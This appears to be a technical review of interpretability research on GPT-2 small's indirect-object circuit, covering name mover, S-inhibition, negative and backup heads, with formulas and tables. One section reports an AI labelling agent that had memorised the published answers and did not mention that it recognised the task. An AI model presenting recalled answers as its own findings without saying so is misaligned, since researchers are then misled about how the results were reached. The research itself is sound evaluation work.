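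In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked inside single heads by splitting each head's matrices with a singular value decomposition, which expresses a matrix as a sum of simple parts that each respond to one input direction and write one output direction. They then trained a mask to switch off as many parts as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. A small subset of the parts was enough for the IOI task, and they concluded that name movers contain several overlapping subfunctions. Any matrix can be split this way, so having several parts isn't evidence of several functions. The stronger finding is that the task uses few of the parts, so the others could serve other functions. They also say that some of the directions remain hard to interpret.

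*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes the query and key weights as well. For the attention from "to" to "Mary", the most important components respond to names in general, to the context around a name, and to prepositions and verbs connected with a person. Ablating them moved attention away from "Mary". The decomposition contained no component specific to "Mary", which the paper lists as a limitation. One would also expect this of a head that attends to whichever name is suitable and copies it.

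"Name mover" accurately describes what heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 do at the end of an IOI sentence. It describes the heads themselves less accurately, because they can also copy tokens that aren't names, and they aren't the only heads that can copy names.

### Automated labelling and memorised answers

Researchers have begun to use language models for this kind of labelling, and the IOI heads are an obvious test because published labels exist. In 2026 one group built an agent around Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model. The agent examined one component at a time, and could request attention maps, project a head's output onto the vocabulary, and patch in activations from other prompts. After each round it revised its hypotheses and planned new experiments. The group compared it with a simpler system that could not revise its first explanation. They used GPT-5 to judge the results against human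 explanations of six published circuits, including IOI in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M.

The agent appeared competitive with the human experts, but both Claude, which produced the labels, and GPT-5, which judged them, had some of the answers in advance. When the researchers asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results, it correctly listed all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads, but its list of duplicate token heads had two wrong entries. GPT-5 also reproduced much of the circuit, though less accurately. It gave 9.6 and 9.9 as the main name movers but omitted 10.0, and it wrongly listed 7.6 as an S-inhibition head.

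This was hard to see from the agent's work. Claude didn't mention that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms, although the simpler system did once call 9.9 a "name mover". Both systems made mistakes, which could suggest they were working out the answers themselves.

To find out how much the systems relied on the evidence, the researchers mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself. Accuracy on the IOI task hardly changed with up to 70% of the shuffled version, but fell sharply for both systems above that. If the labels had come from memory alone, the noise should have made no difference. But the test can't show that the agent would have found the labels without its memory, because a model that remembers the right answer may still abandon it when the data clearly contradict it. A better test would use models of the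 same architecture trained from different random seeds, such as the five that He, Wu and colleagues studied, because a memorised list of head numbers should be of little use there. Even then, the agent could guess the general mechanism. On a task about tracking objects in boxes, Claude said that it didn't know the published circuit but still described a broadly similar algorithm.

The agent's explanation of 9.9 shows that a plausible label can be wrong about copying. Its first results matched the tests above. The head gave 0.81 to 0.87 of its attention to the correct name in the three prompts the agent listed, and its output strongly favoured that name. After more experiments, the agent concluded that the head carries information about position and structure, not the name's identity, because patching the head from another prompt did not transfer that prompt's name. That conclusion is hard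 to reconcile with a copy score above 95%. One possible reason the name did not transfer is that later heads partly compensate when a single name mover changes, so a patch can have little effect on the final prediction even if the head does carry the name.

Published labels can be wrong too. The original study of Llama-7B on the box-tracking task classified 40 heads as fetching the right object. Researchers later checked all 40 on 500 examples. Head 24.5 attended most strongly to the right object in only 17% of them, and its output ranked a wrong object from the prompt first in 66%. An agent that described this head correctly would be scored lower for disagreeing with the published label.

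The researchers proposed an alternative measure that needs no published labels. They swap the OV matrices of two heads, and separately their QK matrices, and measure how much the model's predictions change. If two heads do the same job, they should be close, meaning that the swap makes little difference. A grouping is scored from −1 to 1 by whether heads are closer to their own group than to other groups. For the IOI circuit, the human grouping scored 0.21, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03, and random groupings averaged −0.28. The other name movers were also closer to head 10.0 than heads from other classes.

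This supports grouping the name movers together without relying on anyone's description of them, although 0.21 is a modest score and the swaps used only 40 examples. Because other heads compensate for most of the loss when the name movers are ablated, swapping two name movers might change little even if they did different things.

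## Tracing what tells a mover head where to look

A name mover can copy either name, so whether it writes "Mary" or "John" depends on where it attends. To find what directs its attention, Wang and colleagues searched for earlier heads that influence its query rather than its keys or values. They reasoned that the values seem to carry little more than the names, and that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to hold much information about the task.

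Suppose Mary gives the drink instead of John, so the sentence is "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John", but everything up to the comma is unchanged. Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the keys and values at the first two names are the same in both sentences, in every layer. Only a change in the query at END can therefore move a name mover's attention from one of these two names to the other.

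The key at S2 differs because the name has already occurred once. Ahmad and colleagues found a direction inside head 9.9 along which repeated names get an attention score 2.31 points lower, on average, than first mentions. This could help keep the head from attending to S2, but it can't distinguish IO from S1.

### The heads that write into the query

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find what shapes the name movers' queries at END. When they patched the path from an earlier head to those queries, the fall in the logit difference measured how much the answer depends on that head's contribution to them.

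Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) caused a large fall. When Wang and colleagues patched all four paths at once, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. These heads therefore normally reduce attention to S1, and the researchers named them S-inhibition heads (S for subject).

These heads attend from END to S2 with an average weight of 0.51. They steer the name movers away from S1 but attend little to S1, so the information they use about S1 must already be present at S2.

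The four S-inhibition heads work together, and a fast automatic search can miss some of them. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) tested edge attribution patching, which estimates the importance of every connection from gradients instead of patching each one. It took four seconds on GPT-2 small, but when it discarded about 94% of the connections, it lost some of the heads because their individual scores were low. The paper's hybrid method uses the fast estimate to make a first selection that keeps extra connections, then prunes more carefully. It kept all four heads and took 1,579 seconds, compared with 2,921 for careful pruning alone.

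*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* uses the name "S-inhibition" for a different mechanism in OLMo, a model with about a billion parameters. These late heads attend to the subject and lower its logit directly, whereas the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small work mainly by changing where other heads attend.

### Avoiding a name and avoiding a place

An S-inhibition head could steer a name mover away from the word "John", wherever it occurs, or away from a certain position in the sentence, whatever word is there. Wang and colleagues call these the token signal and the position signal. In an ordinary IOI prompt, both signals point to the same word, so the researchers built altered prompts in which the signals point to different words.

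They changed the prompts by replacing both names with random ones, swapping the first two names, or making the indirect object the subject of the last clause. Combining these changes gives six sets of prompts, counting the original. The sets cover every pairing of a token signal (original, unrelated or opposite) with a position signal (original or opposite).

The researchers then ran the original prompt, replacing the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads with those from one of the six sets. They let this change affect all later heads, because the late heads that write the names also affect one another. The table shows the six cases for "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". A positive logit difference means the model still gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John".

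| Names in the prompt that supplies the outputs | Name to avoid | Place to avoid | Measured logit difference | Fitted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John ... John | John | second name | 3.55 | 3.30 | 0.25 |
| Anna and Peter ... Peter | unrelated | second name | 2.45 | 2.31 | 0.14 |
| John and Mary ... Mary | Mary | second name | 1.77 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| John and Mary ... John | John | first name | −0.99 | −1.32 | 0.33 |
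| Anna and Peter ... Anna | unrelated | first name | −1.96 | −2.31 | 0.35 |
| Mary and John ... Mary | Mary | first name | −3.16 | −3.30 | 0.14 |

In the third row, the outputs come from "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The token signal counts against "Mary", and the position signal counts against the second name, which is "John" in the original prompt. The model still favours "Mary" by 1.77, so the position signal has the stronger effect. In the fourth row, the token signal favours "Mary" and the position signal favours "John". The model now favours "John" by 0.99, so the position signal again has the stronger effect.

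In the last row, both signals are reversed, and the preference for "John" is almost as strong as the original preference for "Mary". The name movers now attend to S1 and copy it.

The fitted values come from a simple formula:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the opposite one. $T$ is 1 for the original token signal, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the opposite one. The largest error in the table is 0.45, in the third row, where the formula gives 2.31 − 0.99 = 1.32 but the measured value is 1.77. For the last row, the formula gives −2.31 − 0.99 = −3.30, which is off by 0.14. The average error is 0.28, or just under 8% of the original logit difference (Wang and colleagues report 7%).

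All six measured values are higher than the fitted ones, so the formula lacks a constant. Adding 0.28 to every fitted value would reduce the average error to 0.10. So a small preference for "Mary" seems to come from something other than these two signals.

Reversing the position signal lowers the logit difference by a similar amount whatever the token signal (4.54, 4.41 or 4.93), so the two signals' effects are nearly additive. Wang and colleagues also report that the two signals together account for the whole average gap between the name movers' attention to IO and to S1.

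The experiment replaced the complete outputs of all four heads, so it can't show where in those outputs each signal is. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, points out the same gap.

### Where the position signal comes from

Wang and colleagues next traced the inputs to the S-inhibition heads. These heads' values at S2 mattered most, and no earlier head had a significant direct effect on their queries. Four heads acting at S2, two duplicate token heads and two induction heads, had a clear effect through the values. Where these four heads attend depends on the position of S1, so their outputs could contain that position.

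To test this, the researchers replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from prompts that had a different position signal. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from prompts with different names in the same places had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore supply the position signal and almost none of the token signal. The token signal probably comes from the word itself, since the vector at S2 still contains the embedding of "John".

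Heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 also help the model reach the right answer through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Wang and colleagues suggest that these three heads amplify the position signal. The duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 seem to work against the right answer through the same keys.

An induction head normally helps the model continue a repeated sequence, so at the second "John" it would favour "went", the word that followed the first one. Here, later heads instead use its output to locate a position in the text, though Wang and colleagues did not work out how they do this.

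They tested what kind of position the signal describes. They took the S-inhibition heads' outputs from prompts with a longer beginning, which moves every name but keeps the distance between S1 and S2 the same. The logit difference barely changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal can't be an absolute position such as "the fourth word". They expected it to be mostly the distance from S1 to S2.

Later work supports the idea that the signal is relative, but not that it measures distance. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) broke the output of GPT-2 small's attention layers into features, using a separate network trained so that only a few features are active at a time. Three features in layer 5 clearly affected the IOI answer, and all three responded to repeated names whose first mention came just before or just after "and". This suggested that the signal records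 only which side of "and" the subject first appeared on.

Two experiments tested the idea by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at S2. In the first, the replacement outputs came from prompts with different names and extra text at the start and between S1 and S2, but with the subject on the same side of "and". This kept 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting the outputs to zero counts as 0%. In the second, the only change to the prompts was to replace "and" with "alongside", and this kept 43%.

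The distance between S1 and S2 changed in the first experiment and stayed the same in the second, so distance can't explain the results. The 43% suggests that "and" isn't the whole explanation either, unless the model treats "alongside" partly as if it were "and".

### A narrow channel between the heads

If the position signal only has to distinguish the first name from the second, a single direction in the residual stream could carry it, with opposite ends representing the two names. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) found such directions in the weights of GPT-2 small.

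They started from the composition score that Elhage and colleagues had introduced. It measures how strongly what one head writes matches what a later head reads. For an S-inhibition head's effect on a mover head's query, it is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\lVert W_{OV}\,W_{QK}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{OV}\rVert_F\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F}$$

where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the S-inhibition head, $W_{QK}$ belongs to the mover head, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. On whole heads, the score was too noisy to be useful. Pairs of heads that work together in the IOI circuit did not reliably score higher than random pairs.

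Merullo and colleagues therefore split each S-inhibition head's OV matrix with a singular value decomposition:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} s_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each of the 64 parts responds to one direction, $u_k$, and writes along one direction, $v_k$, with strength $s_k$. Every $u_k$ and $v_k$ has length 1, so the strength cancels when one part is scored alone:

$$\mathrm{CS}_k = \frac{\lVert v_k^{\top}W_{QK}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_F}, \qquad \mathrm{CS}^2 = \frac{\sum_k s_k^2\,\mathrm{CS}_k^2}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

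The equation on the right follows because the $u_k$ are orthogonal. It explains why scoring whole heads gives such unclear results. Suppose all 64 parts are equally strong, 63 of them score 0.1, and one scores 0.5. The whole head then scores only 0.117, so the one important part barely raises the head's score.

Scoring the parts separately gave much clearer results. Part 2 of head 8.6, counting from zero, matched what mover head 9.9 reads far better than any of the other 63 parts, at five standard deviations above their average. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant parts. Merullo and colleagues call such a link a communication channel. They also found a channel from two parts of duplicate token head 3.0 to the S-inhibition heads. They found no dominant part between previous token head 4.11 and the keys of induction head 5.5, so not all heads that work together are linked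 this way.

To test whether the model uses these channels, they deleted single parts from the weights and measured how much more head 9.9 attended to IO than to S1. Deleting the best-matching part of one S-inhibition head generally lowered this difference by 7% to 14%, though for head 7.3 the deletion had little effect.

Keeping only one part of each S-inhibition head gave a stronger result. With the best-matching part, the attention difference fell from about 0.7 to 0.3, so a single direction per head preserved over 40% of the effect. Keeping the part that each head writes most strongly instead reduced the difference to 0.04.

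The researchers then controlled a channel directly by replacing the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction that its part 1 writes. They varied the vector's length and sign on 100 prompts with IO first and 100 with S1 first. Pushing the vector one way made 9.9 avoid the first name, and pushing it the other way made 9.9 avoid the second, regardless of which was the subject. Directions from other heads didn't have this effect. The inserted vector contained nothing from the prompt, so the channel can select a place without any information about the name there. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the position signal works even when the token signal is unrelated.

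Changing attention doesn't always change the answer, and patching a chosen direction can affect a model through a route that it doesn't normally use. Merullo and colleagues therefore patched the channel between pairs of nearly identical IOI prompts and measured the logits. The logit difference fell by 97.5%, and the model switched to the other name in 35% of cases. In an earlier study that they used for comparison, a baseline raised the logit difference by 8% and caused no switches, while a direction trained specifically to change the answer lowered it by 111.5% and caused switches in 45.1% of cases. The directions from the weights came fairly close to the trained direction's results without any such training.

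### Using the channel to pick an item from a list

A channel that points to positions in the text could be useful well beyond sentences with two names. Merullo and colleagues found that on ordinary web text, the S-inhibition heads are often active in lists. For example, after "serotonin, dopamine, and", they attend to the items already mentioned, which would help the model avoid repeating one.

The researchers designed a task around this, called the Laundry List. One sentence names several things to buy. The next gives the order of buying them but stops before the last item, which the model has to supply. For example, a prompt might list a pencil, a cup and an apple, then mention the apple and the pencil, leaving "cup" as the answer. The second sentence shuffles the items so that the model can't just continue a repeated sequence. The task has 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20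 items.

GPT-2 small got 64% right with three items and did worse with longer lists. It tended to choose the last item of the first list, whether or not it was correct. The S-inhibition heads attended to the repeated items, as they do to the repeated name in the IOI task.

Varying one channel could make 9.9 attend to the first or last item, but not reliably to those in between. The researchers then varied three channels together, leaving out 7.3 because it had mattered least. For each channel they tried values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, giving 9,261 combinations. In one region of this space 9.9 attended most to the first item, in the next region to the second, and so on. Each added item took up a new wedge-shaped region. At around nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to break up.

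They then set the three channels to the region that matched the correct answer's place in the list. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three items. With eight items it rose to about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy with four.

This shows that the channels can direct a mover head to any of several places. The experimenter has to know where the answer is before choosing the setting, so this isn't a way to improve the model. The evidence also only partly supports Merullo and colleagues' explanation for the model's failures on long lists, that the items crowd a limited space. The regions do shrink as accuracy falls, but the model might also fail for other reasons, such as not identifying the missing item. Larger models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, also lose accuracy on longer lists, though more slowly.

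### Finding the links from weights alone

The decomposed composition score needs no prompts, so researchers can use it to find candidate heads that earlier searches missed. Starting from one part of S-inhibition head 7.9, Merullo and colleagues recovered much of the IOI circuit without running the model. The head that best matched what head 9.9 reads was 8.3, which isn't in the circuit.

Head 8.3 seems to mark words to copy rather than words to avoid, as content gatherer heads do in other tasks. At a verb such as "eating", it gives about 35% of its attention to a suitable earlier noun, such as "pork", and about 5% to an unsuitable one. When the researchers added the direction that 8.3 writes, with a large negative multiplier, head 9.9's average attention to the word 8.3 had attended to rose from 9% to 12%, but the effect varied between examples. The researchers had found the possible connection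 in the weights, but they still needed prompts to form an idea of what it does.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) also traces signals in GPT-2 small with singular vectors, but it starts from a head that attends strongly from one token to another in an actual prompt. On 256 IOI prompts, changing the traced signals directly changed the later heads' outputs. The effect on the final answer was less predictable, because later parts of the model also responded.

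Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, took a different approach. A head in GPT-2 small can write only within a 64-dimensional part of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and a later head computes its query from only 64 dimensions. The projection kernel measures how much these two subspaces overlap:

$$\mathrm{PK} = \lVert U^{\top}U'\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

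The columns of $U$ are 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace the earlier head can write to. The columns of $U'$ likewise span the subspace the later head's query reads from. The $\theta_i$ are the angles between the best-matching directions of the two subspaces. Identical subspaces score 64, perpendicular ones score 0, and subspaces that share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular score 10. Two random subspaces of this size would score about 64²/768, or 5.3.

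Unlike the composition score, this measure ignores how strongly a head writes or reads along each direction, so a few large singular values can't dominate the result. Yamagiwa and colleagues calculated it for all 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head. The 20 highest-scoring query links included those from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6 and backup name movers 10.1 and 10.6. Wang and colleagues had used prompts to find the influence on the name movers' queries, and the weights alone now support the same kind of connection.

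In a broader test, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads by score and checked how well the top pairs picked out the 36 heads, of 144, that they counted as having known roles. For connections to queries, the projection kernel scored 0.446 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, and the ordinary composition score got 0.227. A random ranking would score around 0.25, the share of labelled heads, so the composition score did no better than chance. The comparison used whole heads, so it doesn't show whether the projection kernel is better than the decomposed score in *Talking Heads*.

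The measure can't show that the link from 8.10 to 9.6 operates at END, or that its effect is to avoid a name. It also gives low scores to some connections that Wang and colleagues found by patching, such as those from duplicate token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads' keys.

*Weights Read and Write Features* traces the route through head 8.6 by combining weights with activations from actual text. Parts of the outputs of duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 are among the strongest inputs to 8.6's values at S2. Parts of 8.6's output then feed the queries of name mover 9.6 and negative name mover 11.10.

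The paper also looks at why head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, attends to S2, which Wang and colleagues had left unexplained. One part of the head's query weights responds to prepositions such as "to". A matching part of its key weights responds to names and pronouns, and more strongly when they occur a second time. Deleting both parts greatly reduced the head's attention from "to" to the second "John".

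The analysis covers only one sentence, about Mary and John, and its measure of how heads feed one another ignores the normalisation between layers. Some parts of head 8.6 that feed head 9.6 seem to concern gender, including one that promotes male pronouns. In this sentence, avoiding a male name has the same effect as avoiding "John", so telling the two apart would require prompts with two names of the same gender.

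## Recognising heads that push against the answer

Heads 10.7 and 11.10, the negative name movers in GPT-2 small, attend to "Mary" as the name movers do but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues measured this effect by ablating both heads in the 26-head circuit, with all heads outside the circuit mean-ablated. The logit difference was then 4.07, higher than the complete model's 3.56. Restoring only 11.10 lowered it to 3.27, and restoring only 10.7 lowered it to 3.13.

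### Reversing the copy score

The ordinary copy score can't identify such a head, because a head that lowers the logit of every name it attends to would score close to zero, as would a head that has no effect on name logits. Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the sign of the OV matrix before calculating the score, so that, in effect, a name counts if it is among the five tokens whose logits the head lowers most. The negative name movers scored 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

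Reversing the sign of every entry in head A's matrix, from the earlier invented example, would turn the head into a negative mover. When the head attended to "Mary", it would write (−3, −1) instead of (3, 1), and "Mary" would get a logit of −9, the lowest of the three names.

### Hedging against costly errors

Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads help the model hedge. The cross-entropy loss used in training is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is very high when the model is confident and wrong.

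Suppose a model chooses between two names and is right nine times out of ten. If it always gives its choice a probability of 99%, its loss is 0.01 when it is right and 4.61 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.47. If it gives its choice 90% instead, the losses are 0.11 and 2.30, and the average falls to 0.33. The leading name's lead drops from 4.6 to 2.2 logits. A head that always lowered the leading name's logit by 2.4 would therefore reduce the average loss, even though it would push against the right answer nine times out of ten.

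Hedging would do little to reduce GPT-2 small's loss on the IOI prompts, because the model already gives the right name a higher logit than the other name on 99.3% of them. If the logit difference between the two names were the same on every prompt, a value of about 5 would minimise the loss for choosing between them, well above the actual mean of 3.56. If the negative heads do reduce the loss, they must do so on other text.

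### Copy suppression in three steps

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They concluded that its main job is to lower the score of words that the model is about to repeat. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that already appears in the text.
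2. At "and", head 10.7 picks up this prediction through its query and attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" and other words more probable.

In the IOI task, the name movers carry out the first step by copying "Mary". To confirm this, McDougall and colleagues replaced what the negative heads receive from the name movers with activations from three-name prompts. Head 10.7's attention to IO then exceeded its attention to S1 by only 0.08, and head 11.10's by 0.0006. The negative heads attend to "Mary" because the name movers have already promoted it, so ablating the name movers also changes the negative heads' behaviour.

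The weights of head 10.7 support the second and third steps. For the third, McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would output if it attended only to a given token. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". The head also lowers the logits of related forms of a word, such as "prison" when it attends to "prisons".

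To test the second step, they gave the head a query made from one token's unembedding vector, which represents a prediction of that token, and compared it with keys made from every token in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest attention score went to the same token. The match was much weaker when the query came from a token's input representation, so the head responds to predictions in particular. This comparison was needed because GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the head might have been matching any similar vectors.

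The researchers sampled actual text from the 5% of cases where head 10.7 had the greatest effect. All three steps were present in 80% of the sample: a word from the context was among the model's top ten predictions before the head acted, the head gave that word its highest or second-highest attention, and the word was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

### How much of head 10.7 this explains

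McDougall and colleagues report that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. They measured this by replacing the head with a reduced version that could do little except copy suppression. For each earlier token, they kept only the part of the head's output that lowers that token's own logit. They did this only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and used averages for the other tokens.

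They then measured how far each change moved the model's predictions, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. If $\overline{D}_{\mathrm{CS}}$ is the average divergence with the reduced head and $\overline{D}_{\mathrm{MA}}$ is the average when mean ablation removes the head's direct effect, then

$$\text{share explained} = 1-\frac{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{CS}}}{\overline{D}_{\mathrm{MA}}}$$

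The reduced head therefore disturbs the predictions 23.1% as much as removing the whole direct effect does. The measurement excludes head 10.7's effects through later components, but most of the head's effect on the loss is direct.

The share depends heavily on the measure. It is 82% when measured by the head's net effect on the loss, but only 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss, which doesn't let gains and losses cancel. The same procedure also retained more than half of the effect of many other late heads, so 76.9% is less impressive than it would be if an unrelated head scored zero. Head 10.7 still had the highest share of any head in layers 9 to 11.

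The reduced head also keeps the original attention weights for the tokens that pass the filter, so the figure is little evidence of why the head attends to them. In a stricter test, the researchers recalculated each token's attention score using only the model's prediction of that token. This recovered 25% of the effect. Including related word forms and fitting two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary raised the share to 61%. The third step of the mechanism is therefore better established than the second.

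### Why such heads might form

Copy suppression describes what head 10.7 does, and hedging is a possible reason for it, so both accounts could be right. McDougall and colleagues found some support for hedging. GPT-2 small is slightly overconfident on ordinary text, and removing 10.7's direct effect makes it underconfident. They caution that this effect on confidence could be a side effect. The head may instead have formed because earlier heads copy too readily, since a word that has appeared once in a text is more likely to appear again.

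They also considered whether GPT-2's shared embedding matrix causes the problem by making the model too inclined to repeat the current word. But they found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia, a family of open models that use separate matrices, so the shared matrix can't be the whole explanation.

If negative heads form to correct excessive copying, they should develop after the copying heads. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) found this order in three Pythia models. At training step 2,000 in the 160-million-parameter model, heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses the name gave it less than 1% of its attention. At step 3,000, that head gave the name 85% of its attention. The order fits the idea that suppression responds to copying, but Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge that it could also come from the training data.

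*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes a suppressing head that can't easily be explained as correcting the copying head. In small models trained to sort lists, the two heads work in parallel, so the suppressing head has no access to the copying head's output. It still seems to help by making small adjustments to the result. This is closer to hedging than to correction, although a sorting model is much simpler than a language model.

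### A negative head that helps

In their IOI study of GPT-2 medium, Merullo and colleagues found a negative mover head that improves the answer. Head 19.1 attends from END to S2, the second "John", and lowers that name's logit. In path patching, it had the largest effect of any head on the logit difference.

The two models also direct their negative heads' attention differently. Merullo and colleagues traced 19.1's query to heads 16.0, 18.2 and 18.9, which are mostly separate from the heads that steer the ordinary movers, so the movers can attend to "Mary" while 19.1 attends to "John". Attending to "John" doesn't fit copy suppression as 10.7 performs it, because several mover heads have promoted "Mary" by layer 19, and a head that attends to the strongest prediction should therefore attend to "Mary".

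GPT-2 medium also seems to have the other kind of negative head. When McDougall and colleagues repeated their attention test on all its heads, the two that stood out most were among the three that pushed hardest against the right answer on IOI.

Heads like 19.1 may be common. Dahiya and Blondin searched each of the fully trained Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters for the head whose mean ablation lowered the logit difference most. The drops were 2.66, 1.76 and 1.59, respectively. In all three models, this head attended to S2 (with average weights of 0.93, 0.34 and 0.53) and wrote against the repeated name. The search was bound to find a head that helps, but that head could just as well have been an ordinary mover.

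### Before calling a head negative

A simple formula shows how the same kind of head can hurt in one model and help in another. Suppose a head changes the logit of each name by $c$ times its attention to that name, and does nothing else that affects the two names. Its contribution to the logit difference is then

$$c\,(a_{\mathrm{IO}} - a_{\mathrm{S}})$$

where $a_{\mathrm{S}}$ is its total attention to S1 and S2. A mover head has a positive $c$ and a negative mover head has a negative $c$. With $c = -5$, a head that gives 0.6 of its attention to IO and 0.1 to S contributes −2.5. If it swaps the two weights, it contributes +2.5. All four combinations occur:

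| Heads | Name they read | Effect on that name's logit | Effect on the IOI answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 in GPT-2 small | IO | Raise it | Help |
| 10.7 and 11.10 in GPT-2 small | IO | Lower it | Hurt |
| 19.1 in GPT-2 medium | S2 | Lowers it | Helps |
| Copying heads in Pythia 160M, early in training | S1 | Raise it | Hurt |

If patching a head raises the logit difference, the head could belong to the second row or the fourth. The reversed copy score distinguishes these cases by showing the sign of what the head writes, and the attention pattern shows which name it acts on. Neither measures whether the head helps, so the experimenter also has to measure its effect on the answer. In this report, "negative" refers only to the sign of what the head writes, so head 19.1 is a negative mover head even though it helps.

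Some researchers instead classify heads by their effect on the answer. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave Pythia models four examples of number pairs labelled A or B by a hidden rule, then asked for the label of a fifth pair. Some heads supported the right label, and others, which Wang calls cancellers, opposed it. Setting the cancellers' outputs to zero raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule type. But the models could barely do the task beforehand, with accuracy of only 55% to 61% on a two-way choice.

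One group of cancellers helped the 410-million-parameter model on another task, giving antonyms. Removing the group lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56. Whether a head hurts or helps the answer can therefore depend on the task, so any claim that it hurts has to name the task.

Suppression can also help a model when its prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. Earlier work had credited certain heads with recalling facts. Wiegman and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, re-examined these heads and concluded that they suppress the copying of false statements from the prompt. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that such heads suppress copying in general, so strengthening them can also suppress a correct fact.

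Testing heads only as a group can hide these opposing effects. In the same 410-million-parameter model, Wang found that, on one type of rule, removing the supporting heads lowered the correct label's lead by 0.25 and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups together left the lead almost unchanged.

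## Finding the backup heads that appear after ablation

Most classes of heads in the IOI circuit have several members that do much the same job. To check that they had not missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three they knew of at once. To their surprise, this lowered the logit difference by only 5%, or about 0.18.

Removing a single name mover has a similarly small effect. A worked example for TransformerLens, an interpretability software library, sets the output of head 9.9 at END to zero on eight IOI prompts. Direct logit attribution attributes 2.99 of the 3.55 logit difference to this head, so the difference should fall to about 0.57 if nothing else changes, but it falls only to 2.92. Negative name mover 10.7 suppresses the answer less, which adds about 1 to the difference, and head 10.10 promotes "Mary" more strongly, which adds about 0.8. These two changes account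 for about three quarters of the recovery.

### Searching the damaged model

Wang and colleagues looked for the heads responsible by repeating path patching with the three name movers still ablated. Any head that had partly replaced the name movers now had a clear direct effect on the logits.

After the ablation, the main contributors were heads that had previously helped only slightly. Some were S-inhibition heads. From the rest, the researchers kept as backup heads the eight that belonged to no other class and changed the logit difference by more than 2%. The cut-off was arbitrary, and an earlier version of the paper listed head 11.3 instead of 9.0. The researchers report that the exact choice of backup heads makes little difference to how the circuit behaves.

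They also examined what the eight heads do in the undamaged model:

| Heads | Where they attend from END | What they write |
|---|---|---|
| 9.0, 10.1, 10.6, 10.10 | Mostly IO, like the name movers | Raise the logit of IO |
| 10.2, 11.9 | IO and S1 equally | Raise the logits of both names |
| 11.2 | S1 more than IO | Raises mainly the subject's logit |
| 9.7 | S2 | Lowers the subject's logit |

Only the first four closely resemble name movers. The paper describes 9.7 as copying S2 in the main text, but as writing negatively in the appendix. The appendix's description fits the search better, because the listed heads raise the logit difference and a head that copied "John" would lower it. That would make 9.7 a negative mover head that helps, like 19.1 in GPT-2 medium.

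Head 11.2 is harder to explain because it favours "John" in the undamaged model but "Mary" once the name movers are ablated. It may attend differently after the ablation, but Wang and colleagues did not investigate this.

The negative name movers changed too. One reduced the model's preference for "Mary", the right answer, by less than before, and the other, 10.7, now increased it. The small drop of 5% therefore reflects both new support for "Mary" and weaker suppression of it.

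### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

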